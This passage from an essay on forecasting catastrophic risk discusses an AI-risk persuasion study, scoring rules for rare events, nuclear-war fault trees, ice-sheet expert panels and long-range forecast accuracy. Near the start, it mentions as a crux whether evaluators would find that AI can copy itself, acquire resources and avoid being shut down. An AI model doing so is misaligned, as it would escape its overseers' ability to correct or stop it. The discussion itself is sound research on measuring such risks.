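The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates of the long-term risk. Together with the organisers, they came up with about 250 ideas and forecast the 33 most promising. The question that most reduced the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world.

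Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic, Blake, and a concerned participant, Yael, who were the median pair on this crux:

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Current probability of existential catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Probability that the answer to the crux is yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Probability of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Probability of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

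A yes would widen the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, and a no would narrow it to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues took the chance of a yes to be 22%, a compromise between the pair's forecasts, and so expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point.

They conclude from this figure that short-term questions explain little of the disagreement, but a crux can matter a great deal to someone and still have almost no effect on the expected gap. A person with consistent beliefs can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction, because they would already have done so. If we use Yael's own 31.5% instead of the compromise, the crux closes none of the expected gap, which stays at 22.7 points. Yet the answer would move Yael's estimate by 11 points, depending on which way it went.

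The sceptics' low starting point also limits how much they can expect their estimates to change. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1%. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found these abilities, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

### Did the discussion fail?

Participants in both groups could describe the other side's best arguments much as that side did. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence that a lack of understanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. A panel's failure to do this would worry me more than its success would reassure me, because people can recite an argument without having taken it seriously.

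 Some participants also said that the other group had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

There is better evidence that some views were still unsettled. The organisers asked twice about a world in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When the concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their answers made this one of the developments that would alarm them most. When they spent about an hour on it, the median participant gave a lower risk of existential catastrophe in that world than in general, perhaps because early disasters might provoke a strong response. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. More time might therefore have changed some estimates, but it would not necessarily have brought the groups closer together.

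People were also poor at predicting what would change their estimates. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would make little difference, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of increased attention from policymakers. This is a reason to be cautious about any ranking of cruxes, since such rankings rely on people's forecasts of their own reactions.

The other reading is that the discussion worked, and showed that the two sides did not disagree mainly about facts they could share. The strongest support for this reading is that the two sides trusted different people's judgement. One crux was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. This was among the most informative questions for the concerned group, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would not have changed their own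 estimates at all. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

Aumann's theorem helps explain this stalemate. Participants could see one another's probabilities, but they started from different priors and did not trust one another's reasoning enough to treat a probability as evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues add that comments and conversations gave participants little new evidence about what AI would do.

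The second reading fits the results better, although facts still mattered to both sides. Sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems, and concerned participants would have been reassured by years of progress without it. Discussion can spread evidence that somebody already has, as it did at Yucca Mountain, but much of the evidence these participants wanted did not exist yet.

### What locating a disagreement is worth

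A discussion can help researchers decide what to study even if it changes nobody's mind. This one suggested that near-term economic effects, though often debated, would do little to settle the argument about extinction, and that tests for dangerous capabilities mattered to both sides. It also showed that people who argue about whether AI will cause explosive growth have not agreed on what such growth would mean for safety.

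Scholars in adversarial collaborations report similar benefits. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their collaborator's did. But they could learn this from studies they had run together, and it is harder to learn this way about an event in 2100.

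Describing the disagreement is also more useful than reporting an average that hides it. The equally weighted mean of all 22 final estimates is about 12%, which falls between the two camps and represents neither. If the panel had consisted of 20 concerned participants and two sceptics, with the same group means, the overall mean would have been about 22%. With two concerned participants and 20 sceptics, it would have been about 2.6%. The organisers' choice of participants would have changed the result far more than eight weeks of discussion did.

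Some decisions may not require the two sides to agree on a probability. One participant in the sceptical group saw no reason for the policy response to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying to differ from the response to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that officials take a varied set of AI disaster scenarios and ask which government capabilities would help in many of them, instead of ranking the disasters by likelihood.

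In a pilot, most of the decision rules the team tried ranked much the same capabilities highest, including the ability to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries. The result is tentative, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities itself, each at most twice. The approach suits cheap, broadly useful preparations better than costly measures aimed at a single danger. A government deciding whether to halt a profitable technology would still need to know whether the risk was closer to 0.1% or 20%.

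## Estimating and checking very small probabilities

In the follow-up project on AI risk, the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe was less than a hundredth of the concerned participants'. Probabilities as small as the sceptics' are hard to check even when outcomes are regularly observed, and the classical model was not designed for them.

### Why a one-off event doesn't fit the percentile format

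The classical model scores experts on the percentiles they give for a quantity. An analyst could record a one-off event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. An expert who gives the event a 1% chance would then have to answer 0 for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, because they think there is a 99% chance that the outcome is 0. An expert who gives it a 0.001% chance would also answer 0 three times, so the analyst couldn't distinguish the two experts by their percentiles. The model also requires each expert's three percentiles to differ.

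Hanea and Nane describe a milder form of the problem, in which an expert thinks that one of ten healthy coral reefs will probably become diseased. The only lower whole number the expert can give as the 5th percentile is zero, which implies a one in 20 chance that a negative number of reefs will be diseased. This happens because analysts usually treat such counts as if they could take any value, which works well for large counts but badly for small ones.

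If an event recurs, the analyst can ask about its frequency, such as the number of engine failures per million flights, instead of its probability. But nobody can observe the frequency of a catastrophe that would happen at most once.

Cooke's version of the model for yes-or-no events uses a similar calibration statistic but replaces the information score with entropy, which measures how evenly an expert spreads probability over the outcomes. Hanea and Nane warn analysts not to mix the two kinds of question in one study.

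The yes-or-no version needs many more seeds because each answer gives less information about calibration. With percentiles, every seed tests the same prediction about how often the truth falls in each of four intervals, so ten seeds all count towards one comparison. With events, an analyst has to check separately whether things the expert called 1% likely happen about 1% of the time and whether things called 40% likely happen about 40% of the time. If the expert's 1% estimates are accurate, a hundred such seeds would produce one event on average, with a 37% chance of none.

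### What the scores reward

Forecasting tournaments score event probabilities directly. The Brier score, in the version that runs from 0 to 1, is (q − x)², where q is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Lower is better for both. Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

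Suppose an event's true chance is 0.1% and someone forecasts 1%. Compared with a forecast of 0.1%, this raises the expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, and the expected log score by about 0.0067. Forecasting 60% instead of 50% for a fair coin toss raises them by 0.01 and 0.020 respectively. So the error on one coin toss adds as much to the expected Brier score as tenfold overestimates on about 120 of these rare events, but only as much to the expected log score as overestimates on about three.

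The log score is therefore the better choice for rare events. It also gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the event happens, while the Brier penalty is never more than 1.

Luck still affects both scores. As long as nothing happens, whoever gave the lowest probability has the best score, whether or not that probability was right. If an event happens within the first 180 questions, a forecaster who always said 1% then has a better total Brier score than one who always said 0.1%. When the true chance is 0.1% per question, this happens about 16% of the time.

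### How many cases it takes

A significance test shows how much evidence the absence of an event provides. If each case has probability p of producing the event, the chance that n independent cases produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reject a claimed value of p at the 5% level, an analyst needs enough cases for this chance to fall below 5%.

| Claimed probability | Cases without an event needed to reject it |
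|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Rejecting a small claimed probability as too high at the 5% significance level requires roughly 3/p cases in which the event never happens, where p is the claimed probability. For a claim of 1%, the exact number is 299, but even that many cases may not be enough. If the true probability is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance that the event will happen at least once in 299 cases, and the record would then be too weak to reject 1%.

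Evidence against a low estimate can arrive much faster. If someone puts the yearly probability of a disaster at 0.1%, the implied chance of it happening within 50 years is less than 5%, so an occurrence in that time is evidence that the estimate was too low. This helps with industrial accidents, but not with a disaster that would leave nobody to revise the estimate.

Forecasts of global catastrophe have far fewer cases than these. A thousand people's forecasts of the same event can be checked against only one outcome. Asking about catastrophe by 2040, 2050 and 2060 adds little information, because if none happens by 2060, the answer to all three questions is no. Watching 30 countries for ten years gives 300 country-years, but if the danger would strike every country at once, they count as only ten cases.

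In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) reject the obvious estimate from history, which is one nuclear war in 72 years. That one war, the Second World War, began before anyone had nuclear weapons, and the risk in any year depends on how tense relations are. They add that several crises may have come close to nuclear war, and that a sufficiently large war would have left few people alive to record it.

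This last problem is sometimes called the anthropic shadow. Observers' records cannot include a disaster that would have prevented those observers from existing. A record with no disasters is therefore weaker evidence about the risk of the most severe disasters than about the risk of less severe ones.

### Combining estimates that differ by factors of ten

When experts estimate small probabilities, the choice of average can matter more than most of the evidence. If three experts give 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 3.7%, and the highest estimate contributes 90% of it. If they instead give 40%, 50% and 60%, any reasonable average is close to 50%.

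The usual alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the three estimates become about 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.1111. The cube root of their product is 0.0104, which converts back to a probability of about 1%.

| Three estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
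| 0.001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 2.1% |

If the lowest of three estimates falls by a factor of a hundred, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls to about a fifth of its value. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates were.

The right way to average the experts' probabilities depends on why they disagree. If one of them has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that person, the chance of the event is the arithmetic mean. If they all read the same evidence and each one's error is as likely to multiply the answer by ten as to divide it by ten, the geometric mean is a better guide. With equal weights, IDEA and the classical model both use the arithmetic mean for event probabilities, so both would give 3.7%.

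Neither average is right if the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two experts both start from 0.1%, and each sees a different, independent warning sign that raises their estimate to 1%. Someone who knew about both signs would multiply the odds by ten twice and arrive at about 9%, whereas both averages give 1%. This is another reason to let experts share their evidence before anyone combines their estimates.

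The geometric mean assumes that estimates differ by random error around a common value, which doesn't seem true of the two camps in the AI project. The problem with the arithmetic mean, as described earlier, is that it depends on how many people the organisers recruit from each camp. The organisers can avoid choosing between the two means by publishing the individual estimates.

Estimates of zero often need a follow-up question before anyone averages them. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim questioned infectious disease experts who disputed that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. He asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. All but one came to accept that it was possible. The remaining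 expert now gave a reason that other people can examine, which was that public health measures would always be sufficient. But this kind of questioning also risks pushing experts towards the answer the interviewer expects.

### Breaking an event into steps

Analysts often estimate a tiny probability indirectly, by dividing the event into steps that are more likely or more familiar, estimating the probability of each, and combining the results. An event tree starts from an initiating event and follows what might happen next, while a fault tree starts from the disaster and works backwards through its possible causes. The analyst multiplies probabilities when several things must all happen, with each probability conditional on the earlier events, and adds them when any one of several rare causes would be enough.

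Baum and colleagues illustrate the idea with an estimate by Martin Hellman of the yearly risk that a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis leads to full-scale nuclear war:

- Events that could start such a crisis happen 0.06 times a year (three in 50 years).
- One in three of them becomes a crisis.
- The chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon is between 10% and 50%.
- The chance that this use escalates to full-scale war is also between 10% and 50%.

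Multiplying the low values gives about 0.02% a year, and multiplying the high values gives about 0.5%. The estimates for the first two steps come from history, and the other two are judgements about events that have never happened.

Dividing an event into more steps doesn't always add information. Hellman's first two steps both rely on the same single crisis. They multiply to one crisis in 50 years, and the result would be the same however many potential triggers he had counted, because the number of triggers cancels out.

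### A model of nuclear war by mistake

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) is a larger example. Its fault tree covers wars in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches missiles in response.

In the model, a satellite or radar warning leads to a first conference of military staff. If a second type of sensor appears to confirm the warning, they call a second conference. If they are highly confident in the warning, they call a third, at which political leaders decide whether to launch before incoming missiles can disable their forces. During a crisis, a first-stage warning that nobody can explain in time may also reach the leaders. The model also includes the possibility of a terrorist nuclear explosion that looks like an attack by the other country.

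Some inputs come from records. From 1977 to 1983, American systems produced between 43 and 255 first-stage alarms a year. Three of those years had two second-stage alarms each, and the other four had none. The team assumed that Russian systems behaved similarly.

Other inputs are probabilities of events that nobody has observed, such as leaders launching after a false alarm. For these, Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the number of times the event could have happened but didn't. After n such cases, the average probability is 1/(n + 2), which is about 3% for 30 cases, 25% for two and 50% for none. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the starting assumption when there are few cases.

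The team drew 10,000 sets of values from the ranges for all the inputs and calculated the yearly probability of war for each set:

| | Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | Only during a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The upper end of the interval in the first column is 350 times the lower end, and the peace since then does little to narrow it. Even if the probability of war were 7% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of going 40 years without one.

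The tree is more useful for showing which inputs most affect the result. The likelihood of nuclear terrorism, which the team took from a survey of security experts, was very uncertain but had little effect. The number of second-stage alarms, the time leaders have to decide and their readiness to launch mattered much more. An organiser with a limited budget for expert elicitation would do better to spend it on those three inputs.

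The tree also lets analysts compare policies. In the model, the median yearly probability falls from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries visibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives leaders more time to identify a false alarm. It falls to 0.5% if both countries secretly lower their alert level half of the time. These comparisons may be more reliable than the probabilities. An error that doubles the chance of a launch on every path, for example, would roughly double the estimated risk with and without the policy, so the proportional reduction would stay about the same.

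### How a tree can mislead

A tree includes only the paths its makers thought of. Barrett and colleagues left out deliberate attacks and unauthorised launches because they were studying mistakes, but they warn that their model may also miss many ways for a mistake to happen. They expect some of their inputs to be too high, which might partly offset the missing paths, though nobody can say by how much.

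Baum and colleagues later drew up a more complete model with 14 scenarios and a list of 60 historical incidents. They declined to calculate a probability from it because they thought this would require considerable guesswork. Historians disagree about how close many of the incidents came to war. In some accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, one officer on a Soviet submarine prevented the launch of a nuclear torpedo, while in others the crew never came close to launching it.

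A second danger is multiplying the probabilities of events as if the events were independent. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, they occur together 1% of the time. But suppose that relations are tense 10% of the time, and that each safeguard fails 55% of the time when they are tense and 5% of the time when they are calm. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, but both fail at once more than 3% of the time. Barrett and colleagues reduced this problem by modelling crises and calm periods separately, although they treated most of their uncertain inputs as independent.

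Bayesian networks can represent such connections directly. Each node is an uncertain condition, and the analyst gives its probability for every combination of the conditions that influence it. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities, so representing dependence this way requires asking the experts many more questions.

Errors also multiply. If each of five factors is twice as high as it should be, the product is 32 times too high. If each error is equally likely to double or halve its factor, some will usually cancel, and the product will be off by only a factor of two about five times in eight. Errors in the same direction are a realistic worry when one team chooses every value, because a pessimistic team may set each one too high.

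Combining a panel's answers step by step can introduce another error. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that a technology will arrive and the chance that it will cause a disaster if it does:

| Expert | Arrives | Disaster if it arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| B | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| C | 40% | 30% | 12% |

Beard and colleagues point out an inconsistency in surveys about superintelligent AI. The median chance that it arrives is 40% and the median chance of disaster if it arrives is 30%, which multiply to 12%, but the median of the experts' own final answers is 3%. Multiplying each expert's answers before combining them across experts avoids this inconsistency.

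People who agree on a tree can still reach very different answers. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would cause a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would escape containment, but the results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Readers can at least look for the difference in the model's two inputs, which they couldn't do with two bare probabilities. Recent risk models for AI have the same structure and the same problems.

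### Which method to use

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards, a term they use broadly for threats that could end humanity or civilisation. About 45% of their sources relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to data, a model or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI. They then rated ten methods, six of which appear here:

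| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Simple survey of experts | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Weighted average of experts | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi or IDEA | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
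| Bayesian network | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low |

These ratings are informal, and no method came out best on everything. Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use structured elicitation more, especially for AI. They thought Cooke's weights were unsuitable because nobody can test experts on unprecedented events. They inaccurately described the weights as rewarding experts who get closer to the truth. The classical model scores calibration and information, but their main objection doesn't depend on this mistake.

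Seth Baum, who worked on both nuclear-war models, replied the same year in a paper summarised in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank. He argued that the probability of existential catastrophe has two parts, the chance that an event happens and the chance that it is severe enough to be an existential catastrophe. If a nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening and a 10% chance of ending civilisation if it does, the probability that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe is 0.1%. Estimating the second part requires different expertise, because it depends on how well survivors would cope. Nobody knows how much damage would prevent a recovery, according to an online discussion of the paper, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. Two experts could therefore agree about the war and its death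 toll but still give different probabilities of catastrophe.

Baum also noticed that the methods rated as giving better results were generally harder to use. Weighted averaging is an exception in the table, because it is hard to use and its results are still rated poorly. This counts against using the classical model in this field, although the category also included weights based on colleagues' opinions and on forecasting records.

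In their rejoinder, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted that there was a trade-off but argued that researchers could easily improve on both counts. In their first paper, they had already suggested some low-effort improvements, such as explaining the reasoning behind an estimate and stating how uncertain it is. They had also cited evidence that one hour of training in probability noticeably improves forecasts.

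Baum's last point was that a decision doesn't always require a numerical estimate of the risk. If an action reduces a risk and has no drawbacks, it is worth taking however large or small the risk is. Few important actions have no drawbacks. For example, keeping submarines far from an enemy's coast limits what a navy can do, so someone still has to judge whether the reduction in risk is worth it.

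## Whether accuracy on questions that resolve carries over to those that do not

Beard and colleagues thought Cooke's weights unsuitable for existential risk because nobody can test experts on an unprecedented event. Supporters of the weights could reply that analysts in other fields rarely test experts on the target questions either, and instead infer that the best scorers on the seeds will also do best on the targets. Four things have to be true for this inference to work:

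1. Some experts are more skilled than others, and not just luckier.
2. Their advantage lasts.
3. Their advantage carries over from one type of question to another.
4. The target questions are similar enough to the seeds for the same skill to help.

The evidence gets thinner further down the list, and a weighted forecast of catastrophe needs all four.

### What researchers have tested

Experts seem to differ in skill. When Cooke and colleagues scrambled the answers of real panels, the scrambled panels seldom reproduced the pattern of scores in the originals. Real panels also stood out more from scrambled ones when the experts had answered more seed questions (a rank correlation of about 0.4 across the 49 studies), which would not have happened if the experts had differed only by luck.

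There is less evidence that the advantage lasts. Cross-validation can't show this, because all the answers come from the same elicitation. The superforecasters' success in the IARPA tournament is better evidence, but the questions were of the same broad kind as those used to select them.

Some evidence suggests that accuracy on one type of question does not carry over to another. In the two studies that Hanea and Nane cite, one of them about air pollution, experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging dependence between quantities. An expert might, for example, give sensible ranges for two pollutants but misjudge how often both are high on the same day. If this holds generally, weighting experts by their performance on percentile questions would be worse than weighting them equally for questions about dependence, because it would favour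 those who are worse at judging dependence.

Two studies can't establish a general rule, but the result matters for catastrophes, which often happen only when several safeguards fail together. Hanea and Nane also say that researchers don't yet know how well experts can extrapolate to subjects close to their own.

Experts' scores on the seed questions cannot establish whether the target questions resemble the seeds, because that is a judgement about the questions, not the experts.

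### The ice-sheet panels

Two panels have used the classical model to forecast how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea level. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall published the first panel's results in 2013, using ten experts and 11 seed questions. For the second, in 2018, 22 experts each attended one of two workshops, held in the United States and Britain. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) explain that computer models of ice sheets still predict poorly. Satellite records of the ice cover only about 25 years, which is too short to show how much of the recent change is natural fluctuation.

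Replying to critics of the first panel in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) accepted that measurements may be unable to validate the models, but added that "we can validate the experts who assess the uncertainties". This is true of the experts' answers to the seed questions, but whether it is true of their forecasts for 2100 depends on the four conditions above.

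The 2018 panel's seeds were 16 glaciology questions whose true values the organisers could retrieve (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024, *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*). The target questions asked how snowfall, surface melt and the flow of ice into the sea would change on each ice sheet if warming levelled off in 2100 at 2 °C or 5 °C above preindustrial temperatures. The table gives the combined forecasts for sea level rise since 2000, in centimetres, with 90% intervals in brackets.

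| Year | 2 °C of warming | 5 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 10 (1 to 27) | 12 (1 to 38) |
| 2100 | 26 (3 to 81) | 51 (7 to 178) |
| 2200 | 72 (5 to 231) | 130 (5 to 750) |
| 2300 | 120 (0 to 426) | 225 (14 to 988) |

When the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of glaciers are included, the upper estimate of sea-level rise by 2100 under strong warming exceeds two metres. Bamber and colleagues recommend that planners allow for a rise of this size.

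Nobody has observed ice sheets in a world 5 °C warmer, so none of the seeds can have come from such observations. This may not matter much for the middle of the forecast. In the average forecast for 2100 under strong warming, Greenland contributes about half of the rise, roughly as it does now. In the highest tenth of outcomes, Greenland's share falls to about 30% and West Antarctica contributes the most, 95 cm out of 194. Bamber and colleagues think this reflects instabilities that take hold only at higher temperatures. Accuracy on the seeds is therefore probably better evidence of who can judge the middle of the range than of who can judge the top, which matters most for building sea walls.

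Bamber and colleagues compare their method to weighting climate models by how well they reproduce 20th-century temperatures. But a climate model applies largely the same equations to the past and the future, so its record tests the equations that produce the forecast. A glaciologist might answer a seed question from long familiarity with the measurements, then forecast the year 2200 from a theory about collapsing ice cliffs that the seed question did not test.

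The panel also needed skill at judging dependence. For example, the experts considered how likely surface melt in Greenland was to exceed its 95th percentile if the flow of ice into the sea had exceeded its own 95th percentile. The answer would be 5% if the two were independent. Including the experts' judgements about dependence raised the forecasts by roughly 15%. But the experts were weighted by how well they gave percentiles for single quantities, which may not predict skill at judging dependence and may even predict poor judgement of it. The published forecasts also apply the dependence that experts judged for 2100 under strong warming to every other date and to the milder scenario.

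Even on the seed questions, the test did not establish which glaciologists to trust, because leaving out three questions could shift all the weight from one expert to another. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for 20 of the experts 560 times, leaving out a different set of three seed questions each time. Twelve experts never received any weight. Of the other eight, seven received all of it in some calculations and none in others.

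The seed questions seem to have worked well for deciding whom to leave out but poorly for ranking the rest. If the eight gave similar forecasts for 2100, which of them got the weight hardly matters. If their forecasts differed widely, giving the top scorer all the weight would make the result depend heavily on the organisers' choice of questions, and spreading it over all eight would be safer. The swings come from cross-validation, so they don't show that the published forecast relied on one person.

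The optimised combination for the 2013 panel gave weight to only two of the ten experts. Hanea and Nane found that removing either of them barely changed its calibration score, but removing one of the unweighted experts lowered the score from 0.7 to 0.3. Both scores are good by their standard, so the drop alone isn't alarming. But it is strange that removing an unweighted expert affected the score more than removing either of the weighted ones.

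The 2018 panel also gave a wider range for 2100 than the 2013 panel, although it assumed less warming (2 °C instead of 3.5 °C). Between the two panels, researchers had added new mechanisms to their models, including the collapse of ice cliffs. The 2013 panel may have been overconfident about the targets despite its good score on the seeds. Or its range may have been reasonable given what people knew, since new evidence sometimes widens a sensible forecast. Observations won't settle this for decades, but the first panel could hardly have learned about a mechanism missing from its models by answering seeds about measured ice.

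### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some of the few long-range forecasts that researchers can now score. In 1988 and 1997, he asked people how likely various countries were to test a nuclear weapon and declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he also asked how likely various borders were to change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last questions resolved in 2022.

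The comparison of specialists with forecasters from other fields uses the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1. The scores in the table are averages over all three periods.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| 25-year questions | 42 | 40 |
| Changes that happened | 5 | 9 |
| Specialists' average score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score for always giving the overall frequency | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |

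Both groups did better than someone who knew only how often changes happened. Specialists had no advantage on borders but a clear one on nuclear weapons. There, the two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the specialists were much better at telling which countries would go nuclear.

A follow-up paper, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures this ability to tell countries apart. Specialists gave a country that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years a higher probability than one that did not about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the other forecasters. Their advantage also grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. The paper suggests that the forecasters were unusually able and that most of the questions were fairly easy.

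These results suggest that forecasting 25 years ahead is not always hopeless. They also give some hope that short-term results can show on which subjects long-term forecasts deserve trust. Specialists had an advantage at short range on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders. But this compares just two subjects. The short and long forecasts also overlap, because something that happens within five years has also happened within 25. For example, anyone who predicted Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests in 1997 was right at all three ranges.

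The evidence on nuclear weapons is weaker than one would expect from the number of questions. The five changes involved only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on both the 1988 and 1997 lists and India was on the first. Tetlock and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the groups, but their test treats 126 combinations of country, year and period as separate evidence. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists. Most forecasters made all their nuclear forecasts in about an hour, roughly one a minute. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and say they were surprised to find anything worth publishing.

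The study also doesn't test performance weighting, because it identified specialists by the careers they reported, not by their scores. To support weighting, researchers would need to show that the people who did best on five-year forecasts also did best on new questions with a 25-year horizon.

Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists to overstate the spread of nuclear weapons because alarm makes their field look important. The specialists did overstate it, but less than non-specialists did. Both groups underestimated how much borders would change.

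Extending any of this to catastrophes would be risky. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects in which between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round very small probabilities down to zero, and 65% of their answers were zero. The study therefore can't distinguish someone who puts a danger at 1 in 100 from someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000.

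Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, the specialists' advantage would have been larger. If there had been a nuclear war, that one event would have eliminated the lead they had earned on many ordinary questions, and such a disaster is the outcome that matters in forecasts of catastrophe.

### The first results of the Persuasion Tournament

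The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked the same people about the next few years and about the rest of the century. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened. The first three rows are standard tests of language models, and the last is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

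| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On climate technology, the forecasters instead overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median expert had expected 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million.

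In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. An analyst would therefore have favoured the experts after using only the AI questions as seed questions, but the superforecasters after using only these climate questions. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

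Neither group's typical member did better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or slow trends that continued. This limits what the scores can show about catastrophes, since a rule that always predicts no change would never predict one.

In the tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters therefore did not lean towards either side of the argument about long-term risk. The institute concludes that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe.

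Given this result, neither sceptics nor people who are worried can say that good forecasters agree with them. But it doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions, because nobody knows which long-term estimates are right. Forecasters who are accurate in the short term might disagree about 2100 and still be right more often than other people.

Thirty-eight questions may also be too few to measure skill well. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in participants' scores reflected lasting skill and the rest was luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would then appear as 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation that a sample of 169 people could distinguish from zero. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. The institute plans to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about existential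 risk.

### What seeds for a technological catastrophe would test

Benchmark scores are the easiest source of seed questions for AI. The questions resolve quickly and have clear answers, and organisers can write one for each benchmark. But the results tend to move together. Multiplying the probabilities each group gave to the four AI outcomes in the table gives the experts a product about 65 times the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence in the experts' favour if the four questions were independent, but faster AI progress in general would have pushed all four results the same way. If they amount to one question of average difficulty, the ratio is about 2.8.

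Benchmarks also test only forecasts of whether a dangerous capability will arrive, not forecasts of how likely a disaster is if it does. Someone could predict the capability very well and have no special insight into what people, companies and governments would then do.

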